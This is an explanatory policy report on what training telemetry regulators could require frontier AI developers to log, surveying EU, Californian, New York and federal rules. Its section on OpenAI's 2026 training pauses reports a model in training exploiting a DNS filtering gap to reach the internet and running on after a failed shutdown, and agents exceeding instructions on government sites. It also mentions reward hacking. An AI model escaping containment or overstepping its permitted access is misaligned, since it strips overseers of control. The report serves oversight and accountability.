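# Training-Time Telemetry That Regulators or Auditors Could Require AI Developers to Log

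## How a frontier model is trained and what its developer records

Training telemetry consists of the measurements and event records that a developer produces while training an AI model. It includes how fast the model's errors shrink, how well the hardware is working, when the run crashed, and which saved copy the engineers resumed from. AI rules mostly call for descriptions of the finished model and the results of tests on it, rather than telemetry. Deciding which telemetry a regulator or auditor should be able to demand requires some knowledge of how training works and what records it produces.

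A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights over hundreds of thousands of small steps until those probabilities, and later the model's whole answers, are what the developer wants. Frontier developers, the companies working nearest the limit of current capability, publish little about this process, so it is easiest to study in smaller models built in the open. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The initial training job took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs), which would cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Frontier runs are far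 bigger, but the openly documented models share the same broad sequence of stages.

### Pretraining

Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. At each step, the training program computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one in four, the loss on it is ln 4, about 1.39.

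To reduce the loss, the program computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector, and it measures how sensitive the loss on the latest batch of text is to changes in the weights. On Marin 32B, a model from an open project that began at Stanford, the norm was usually around 0.2, and Marin's engineers noticed that much higher values often came just before a sudden jump in the loss, called a loss spike. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in response to the gradient. For Olmo 3 32B, it rose to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to about a tenth of that.

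Besides these curves, engineers monitor the hardware. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, expected a steady 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second and treated any lasting deviation as a sign of a problem. The team also logged GPU temperatures, memory use and utilization, with automatic alerts for abnormal readings. The size of a whole run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Pretraining Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball model took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

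The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. Checkpoints let a run resume after a crash. They also let developers compare ways of continuing a run. The SmolLM3 team took the checkpoint from around the 7-trillion-token mark and trained it further on each of several data mixtures to see which worked best. Developers can also run a held-out evaluation on a checkpoint, a test that uses material kept out of training, such as new maths problems.

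SmolLM3's training run shows why developers keep such records. For two days the logs looked fine. Then, at about 1 trillion tokens, a checkpoint did worse on evaluations than the team's older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same point in its training, although the loss was still falling. The cause was a bug in how the software set the starting weights when it split the model across processors, and the team restarted the run from the beginning. The team could spot the problem only because it had kept evaluations of the older model's intermediate checkpoints.

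### Mid-training

Mid-training lowers the same loss on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and question answering, followed by a short stage on long documents. The engineers ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights, so no single run produced the model used in the next stage.

Loss values from before and after a change in the training data are not quite comparable, because loss depends on the text as well as on the model, and some text is easier to predict. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, warns against comparing Snowball's loss with that of an earlier Marin model because Snowball's data contained more code, which lowers the loss. A loss curve is therefore easy to misread without the dates of the data changes.

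Test questions can also leak into the training data at this stage and distort evaluation scores. Marin's engineers found that a cached copy of a maths dataset had put questions from the GSM8K test, a standard set of school maths problems, into the training data of their 32B model. This lowered the model's score instead of raising it, because the model had seen the questions in a different format from the one the test used. It scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The team went back to the checkpoint at step 160,000 and repeated the stage with cleaner data.

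### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) uses "post-training" for everything done to the model from this point on. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers by lowering the next-token loss on those answers. Olmo 3 32B had about 2.25 million such examples. The standard dashboard for this stage is sparse; *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay) lists training loss, validation loss (the loss on held-out text) and gradient norm. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, compared the results on benchmarks, then asked the candidates a series of informal questions and merged two of them. A preference-tuning stage followed, using pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak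 model. In this stage, the loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer of each pair.

Reinforcement learning came last. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward. For a maths problem in Olmo 3 it is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, while for open-ended chat a second language model gives a mark between 0 and 1. What the program works with is each answer's reward minus the average of its group:

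A = r − mean(r)

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25, so each right answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight get the same score, each counts for zero and the program discards the group.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the engineers also removed prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Average reward therefore depends partly on which prompts were kept, and someone without the filter settings could wrongly conclude from a flat reward curve that the model had stopped improving. A rising curve is ambiguous too, since a model can learn to exploit the grader (reward hacking) without getting better at the task.

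The KL divergence from the starting model, which also often appears at this stage, measures how far training has shifted the model's behaviour. It is the average of ln(p_new / p_old) over the new model's own outputs. Suppose the starting model answers a question yes or no with equal probability, and the trained model answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Some recipes add it to the objective as a penalty. Olmo 3 (Ettinger et al.) omits the penalty, as several other teams have done, and reports that training stayed stable. A rule that required developers to log "the KL penalty" would therefore produce no data for Olmo 3, although its developer could still calculate the divergence by running two checkpoints on the same outputs.

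The same training stage can raise a model's score on one held-out test and lower it on another. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 77.9 on a test of instruction following after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference tuning and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the same three checkpoints scored 69.6, 74.6 and 71.6. Someone who sees only the finished model's scores cannot tell which stage raised or lowered them.

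### Four kinds of record

The simplest records are numerical series: loss, gradient norm, learning rate, reward and throughput, each logged with a step number. These series take up little storage. Marin's largest model so far, which has 535 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million tokens per step. Its entire loss curve, at about 390,000 steps, would fit in a modest spreadsheet file.

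Event records list the crashes, restarts, configuration changes and manual overrides during a run, and when each happened. Without them, the series can be almost impossible to interpret. Marin's engineers added a filter to their 32B run around step 72,200 to limit unusually large weight updates, then accidentally switched it off for a few thousand steps somewhere between 74,000 and 80,000. They think this may have contributed to the worse instability that followed, but the loss curve alone would not show that the filter had been off.

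Events also make it unclear what counts as one run. The same team tried several times to rescue training from step 80,000, then gave up and changed the model's architecture, and later abandoned a whole mid-training attempt. Its total of 6.437 trillion tokens for the final model excludes all of this discarded work. By contrast, Olmo 3's developers released two models from one reinforcement learning run, Olmo 3 after 750 steps and Olmo 3.1 after another 21 days, at step 2,300.

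Stored artifacts, such as checkpoints, datasets and samples of what the model wrote during training, take up the most space. At two bytes per parameter, a single checkpoint of the 535-billion-parameter Marin model is about a terabyte. Samples take less space, and developers are tempted to trim them. *Logging & wandb*, the manual for the reinforcement learning tool retrain, lists the reward and length of each answer among the logged fields, along with the first 200 characters of the prompt and the first 500 of the answer. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, so a 500-character excerpt would omit nearly all of the reasoning that earned the reward.

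Developers' decisions tend to be recorded less well than technical data. SmolLM3's developers chose to restart training, and Olmo 3's developers chose which checkpoints to merge partly by asking them informal questions, which produced no scores. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that experiment-tracking software captures settings, data versions and metrics in fine detail but often omits who approved a change, under what conditions and why. It recommends keeping approvals and waivers, including the approval to start a large training run, in the same time-stamped record as the technical data.

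Their complaint fits a general pattern in which engineers log what helps them build the model. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects commonly logged performance, but their ordinary logging left out measures of fairness, privacy and explainability. These were not frontier projects, so the finding applies only loosely to frontier developers. Still, it suggests that a logging duty will take little extra work where it overlaps with engineering needs, but will otherwise require new habits.

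### Logs of training and logs of use

Most law on AI logging concerns systems in operation rather than their training. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, so that regulators can check whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was live that day and what instructions it was running under. Such a log can identify the model that gave the advice. Investigators would look to training telemetry to learn how the model came to behave that way and whether its developer saw warning signs months earlier.

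### What developers publish

Open developers differ in how much they release. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with training data and code. Olmo, SmolLM and Marin are open-source. Olmo 3's release includes training logs and the intermediate checkpoints from every stage.

Marin goes further and publishes while training is still under way. For the 535-billion-parameter run, Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) directed readers to a live report, a public issue tracker and a purpose-built dashboard. The project also publicly predicted the final benchmark score, based on runs 300 times smaller, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026. Dial's account plots the loss at every logged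 step and marks where the engineers changed the data, the context length and the way processors exchange data. None of this took a large staff; on most days a single person kept an earlier run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

Outside researchers use such records to study how training changes models and to catch mistakes. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces how post-training changes what models do with the information they hold. It follows the change stage by stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss open model, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, it compares only the start and end of post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the digital fingerprint of the main OLMo 2 1B release does not match that of the mid-training checkpoint that should be identical to it.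 If this can happen to a developer that publishes nearly everything, a regulator should not assume that private records of model lineage are correct.

Even the open record is less complete for the later stages of training. Feuer notes that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public, and that other young labs have bought closed datasets from brokers.

The leading closed developers disclose much less. Models such as Claude and GPT are available only through their makers' interfaces, and their weights and training data are not released. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. Some commercial developers disclose more. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the model's size (1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time) and describes the company's approach to pretraining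 and reinforcement learning. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports held-out loss at several scales, falling from 0.890 bits per byte of text at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.587 at 10²⁴. But a few points chosen by the company provide much less information than a step-by-step log with restarts marked. Closed developers almost certainly keep such logs, since it is hard to see how anyone could manage a months-long run without them. It is much harder to tell from outside how long they keep the logs and whether they record who approved what.

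## What laws and codes already require developers to keep

Several laws and codes now require frontier developers to produce documentation and, in some cases, to keep it for years. Most of it consists of test results and prose, such as descriptions of the training process, risk assessments and incident reports. The closest these rules come to telemetry is requiring a few totals, such as the compute and energy used in training. None specifically requires a developer to keep a loss curve, a reward log or a list of restarts.

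### The AI Act's technical documentation

The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. *Annex XI* of the Act lists the technical documentation they must draw up. They must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how they obtained and filtered the data. They must also state the computing resources used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

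A stricter tier applies to models "with systemic risk". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that in practice these are models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is about 80 times the compute used to pretrain Marin's Snowball model. Developers in this tier must also document their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Models outside this tier can be exempt from the documentation duty if their developers release them under a suitable open-source licence, so filing requirements may be lightest for the developers that already publish the most.

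Compute and training time are single numbers. A regulator could use them to check roughly whether a model had crossed a legal threshold, but not to find out when the run crashed, when the engineers changed the data or which checkpoint they went back to. Annex XI also has one looser item, "other relevant details related to the training", which the Commission might argue covers restarts and reward curves. A developer could reply that a paragraph of description is enough, and the annex does not settle the matter. Article 53 of the Act lets the Commission amend the annex as technology changes, so a more precise list would not need a new law.

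The Act also excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market (Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that abandons a large run can therefore reasonably argue that it owes no Annex XI documents about it. However, the Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It is unclear how the two rules apply together to a run that never leads to a product.

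### The Code of Practice

Annex XI is only about a page long. The much longer General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a developer can satisfy it and the Act's related safety duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, Kodama and Chen note, and developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

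The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for the information Annex XI requires. It recommends 400 words for the main stages of training and 200 for how and why the developer made its key design choices. Developers need to report training energy to only two significant figures. The form also has a heading for training compute, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer could name Olmo 3's training stages in 400 words, but could hardly explain the failed attempts to rescue Marin 32B.

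Another box is for evidence of the model's identity, such as a secure hash (a short fingerprint computed from the model file). This evidence would help identify the released model, but not the checkpoints it came from. In OLMo 2, researchers found a fingerprint mismatch between a release and one of its checkpoints.

Developers must keep the form up to date and keep old versions until ten years after the model reaches the market. The AI Office sees the answers about training only if it requests them, and national authorities must request them through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model do not get those answers from the form. Officials who receive them must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Developers also commit to protecting the documents "from unintended alterations", which covers file corruption more clearly than deliberate edits.

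#### Records of incidents

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies only to models with systemic risk. According to recital (j) in the chapter's preamble, developers need ways to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because by the time they learn of one, the information that would explain it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

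This is a good argument for training telemetry, but the Code's specific measures do not go as far as requiring it. Measure 9.2 requires incident reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. Suppose a model deletes a hospital's backups while trying to free up storage, and investigators suspect that reinforcement learning had trained it to finish tasks whatever the consequences. To check, they would need reward scores and sample answers from training done months or years earlier.

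Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep the information they gathered for incident tracking and reporting for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Engineers keep ordinary reward logs for a different purpose, so a developer could probably delete one after training without breaching this measure, as long as nobody had yet connected it to an incident.

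#### Samples from evaluations

The Code is much more specific about tests. A developer must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, although the AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Under Measure 7.3, the report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test. It also has at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that bear materially on a risk.

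Five samples can show an outsider what a test looks like, but they are poor at revealing rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its answers, five random samples have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including at least one bad answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 samples. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later, which is probably the more useful part of the measure. To comply, a developer must have stored all the outputs or be able to rerun the test on the same version of the model. This is in effect a modest duty to store raw material, though the Code does not use that wording.

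The samples do not have to be produced during training. The Code does commit developers to lighter evaluations at trigger points during training, such as when a set amount of compute has been used, but developers choose those points.

Measure 7.5 is more closely related to the training process. It requires the Model Report to include information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in the risk landscape. One example is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, becoming less legible to humans. Developers read this reasoning partly to catch bad behaviour. Showing that it has become less legible requires reasoning samples from earlier models or checkpoints, but the measure does not require developers to keep them. Without these samples, a developer could report that legibility was "broadly unchanged" and the AI Office would have little evidence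 with which to check the claim.

#### Records of decisions

The rules cover decisions better than the training process. In the Model Report, developers must justify their judgement that the model's risks are acceptable and describe how they decided to proceed. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and to give these to the AI Office on request.

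Developers also commit to keeping track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. They need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This is sensible if they collect emails and approvals written at the time, but much weaker if someone writes a new account years later, knowing how things turned out. The wording also makes it somewhat unclear whether the ten-year period applies to these decision records or only to the technical descriptions.

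The public sees at most a summary of the Model Report. Developers publish it, with sensitive commercial information removed, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, require access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn. So far it says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues". Developers have until 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 into compliance (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

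The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not postpone this enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Omnibus did postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules include Article 12's logging duty, so even the Act's requirement to log AI systems in use is not yet in force.

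Article 91 of the Act gives the Commission broad power to request information. It can ask for the documents that developers have to draw up or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office could presumably ask for a loss curve or a list of restarts, if it could explain how the request related to compliance.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the European Commission to demand source code, weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation's article on access mentions logging only once, in a provision that lets the Commission require a developer to turn off logs that would track the evaluators.

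But these powers cover only records that still exist. A developer that deleted its reward logs under an ordinary storage policy before any request arrived could truthfully answer that it had none. Developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to Article 91 requests, but it would be hard to call that answer any of these. The EU already has the power to request records, so a new logging duty would mainly need to make developers keep them.

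### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments and their results. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the system card that many developers already release with a model can serve as this report.

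These are summaries for publication, and SB 53 sets no general duty to keep records of the tests behind them. Its main retention rule concerns redactions. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must explain why and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover a raw evaluation transcript that was never part of the published document.

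For models used internally, SB 53 goes further than the EU's documentation rules. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials can therefore learn about a model well before its release. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to Plural Policy. They cover only what the developer has assessed.

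SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Such deception could happen during training, and the developer's logs would be the obvious place to look for it. SB 53 does not require those logs, so a developer that records little may miss incidents it would otherwise have to report.

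SB 53 could still require telemetry indirectly, because it makes a large developer's commitments in its own framework legally binding. A developer that promised to keep all its reward logs for five years would break the law if it deleted them after two. But developers write the frameworks and can leave such promises out. The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, which is less than half of what Olmo 3's initial training job would cost at ordinary GPU prices. A frontier run costs far more.

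New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. She objected that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Anyone drafting a logging requirement should expect the same objection.

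The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained the most demanding record-keeping rule of any of these state measures. Developers would have had to keep records of their safety tests and results, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. California's law has no such rule, and the amendments that aligned the two laws appear to have removed New York's. Even the original rule would not have covered the training run.

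Commentators disagree somewhat about how closely the final New York and California laws match. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, while Kodama and Chen read New York's version as requiring more detail in the framework. The deadlines for reporting incidents do differ, with New York allowing 72 hours and California 15 days. New York's reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will run the scheme. That office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

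The office's power to make rules may matter more for telemetry than anything in the statute's current text. The office might be able to specify which records must support an incident report, but a rule requiring continuous training logs would probably be challenged as exceeding the statute.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois has since adopted a framework similar to California's. It describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. Training records would help with those checks, which have so far relied mostly on documents that the companies write.

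### Federal measures

The US government came closest to collecting information about training runs as they happened when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. US companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the next six months. The rule would also have covered computing clusters with very fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that peak would reach the training threshold in just under 12 days. After a company reported, the bureau could have asked how it was protecting the training process, who held the model's weights and what adversarial testing had found.

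The quarterly notices would have given the government something close to a dated register of large runs, including some that companies later abandoned and would otherwise never have mentioned. The proposal did not require step-by-step telemetry. It rested on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final.

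Federal policy has since turned towards finished models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Pretraining ends well before then, so testers could examine the model's behaviour but would still depend on the developer to learn how training produced it.

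### The gap

The table shows how well the main instruments cover each kind of record that training produces. They cover decisions best, at least in summary, and numerical series worst, even though numerical series are the cheapest to store and developers almost certainly have them already.

| Instrument | Numerical series | Event records | Stored artifacts | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Totals for compute, training time and energy | None named | None; a description of the data | Main design choices and reasons |
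| Code of Practice, Transparency chapter | Totals, kept 10 years | None named | None; a fingerprint of the released model where available | About 200 words on design choices, kept 10 years |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Evaluation results, but no training series | Serious incidents, kept 5 years | At least five samples from each relevant evaluation | Reasons for proceeding; key risk decisions |
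| California's SB 53 | None | Critical safety incidents | None | Published framework and risk summaries; redacted parts kept 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Safety incidents, reported within 72 hours | None | Framework and transparency report much like California's |
| 2024 federal proposal, never adopted | None | Quarterly notice of planned large runs | None; questions about who holds the weights | Questions about security measures |

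## Deciding what a logging duty is for and when it is reasonable

A regulator needs to decide first what the records are for. If it simply tried to fill every empty cell in that table, it would end up with a huge archive and little idea what to look for in it. The four main purposes are to warn of danger while a model is still training, to reconstruct an incident afterwards, to check a developer's claims about safety, and to confirm that no large run went undeclared. Each purpose requires different records. OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026 make good test cases, because most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI.

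### OpenAI's training pauses

The first pause followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from 18 August, says the company stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI was also cautious because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy.

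OpenAI also disclosed in the post that it had concentrated on monitoring the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

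On 20 September a model in training got past the new safeguards during a search task in which it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

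Outsiders cannot easily establish even the dates of the pauses. OpenAI's August post does not give a start date for the two-week pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the first halt in July, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company first mentioned pausing some work in August. Radar Digital reports that the September pause lasted 11 days, counting from the breach. Condon reports that the decision to halt development came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, which would make the wider pause about six days. A dated list of which jobs stopped and restarted would settle these dates.

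### Four purposes and the records they need

#### Warning during training

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can still act on it. The September episode lasted about two and three-quarter hours, so a regulator that received logs every month, or even every day, would have learned of the breach after it was over. When a danger develops this quickly, the developer's own monitors have to give the warning, and an outsider can only check that they work. To do that, the outsider needs three times for each serious alert: when the monitor raised it, when a member of staff looked at it, and when the model stopped. OpenAI's figures would have stood out because the run continued for 150 minutes after the alert, while the August policy allowed staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

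Other dangers, such as Astra's growing skill at cyberattacks, build up over weeks, and a regulator could receive warnings about these directly. The relevant records are dated evaluation results for successive checkpoints and the level at which the developer had promised to act. A short notice would be enough, and sending every reward score from the run would probably make the warning harder to find.

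#### Reconstructing an incident

Investigators need far more detail than someone waiting for a warning. For the September breach, they would want the network logs, the commands the model issued and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. They would also want the settings of the DNS filter and the shutdown system, with a history of changes to both.

Investigators would also need the rewards. The model was in reinforcement learning, so if an answer it got from the chatbot earned a high score, the training program may have made the model more likely to use the chatbot again. Two and a half hours is long enough for this to happen many times. To find out whether training reinforced the behaviour, they would have to compare checkpoints from before and after the breach and look at the scores of the answers in between. OpenAI may well have done this, but an outsider would need the same checkpoints and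 scores to repeat the check.

Logs can also settle disputes about what happened. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. A record of each agent's actions, matched to the website's own logs, could probably show whether Transluce was right. OpenAI would have to keep that record for months, because the incidents came to light well after they happened.

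#### Checking safety claims

OpenAI had made a safety case for the September run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run's risks were acceptable. IANS quoted the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about internet access was wrong. Monitoring worked as assumed, but the shutdown that should have followed failed. To check the safety case before the run, an outsider would have needed the results of attempts to break through the network barrier, including any that OpenAI's testers had not thought worth writing up.

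Auditors need another kind of record to check claims about coverage. OpenAI announced in its August post that the new monitoring was mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. Monitoring logs alone cannot confirm this, because an unmonitored run would leave no log. An auditor would also need a separate list of every run subject to the requirement, to find any that lack a monitoring log.

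There may soon be more such claims to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

#### Finding undeclared runs

Confirming that no large run went undeclared requires a complete list of runs, but the least detail about each one. Each run's date, size and purpose would be enough if someone could compare the total size with the hardware the developer had available. Reward curves and samples would add almost nothing.

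Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that its largest planned run was on hold, though the company is not known to have hidden a run during either pause. OpenAI said openly that smaller training runs continued in the meantime, and a less honest developer could have carried on with the large run by splitting it into pieces.

OpenAI already has part of the necessary list. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including reinforcement learning jobs, where models write answers. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It might not track pretraining runs, since the model mostly learns from existing text without writing any.

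### What the main proposals would record

Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed ways to give outsiders more information about training. They disagree mainly about whether outsiders should get the developer's summary or the underlying records.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, relies on summaries. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Before a frontier run begins, the developer would share eight kinds of information:

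- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute
- a description of the pretraining data
- the expected capability level and any risk threshold the model might approach
- how the company will monitor progress and risks during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and computing power of the cluster
- the security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

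Belfield answers the complaint about burden by arguing that companies must already have all of this information to plan the run. Some items can also be checked against each other. Suppose a developer declares 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100 processors. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the cluster would finish in about 29 days. If the developer also forecasts 100 days of training, the regulator has good reason to ask what the processors will do for the other 71 days. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and they don't record what happened during the run.

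Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, also starts with summaries but keeps the underlying records obtainable. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes confidential filings on how far AI has taken over a developer's own research. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal follows the approach of US securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and promptly report major events. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

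ARI wants these filings to rest on measures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of the AI's output that a person reviews. A developer's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, could only supplement them. The developer would face penalties for failing to keep internal records, which the regulator could open if a filing raised questions. The regulator would learn a lot from the filings about who is doing the research but much less about how any particular model was trained. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI disclosure framework in October, while a federal task force was working on the government's relationship with developers.

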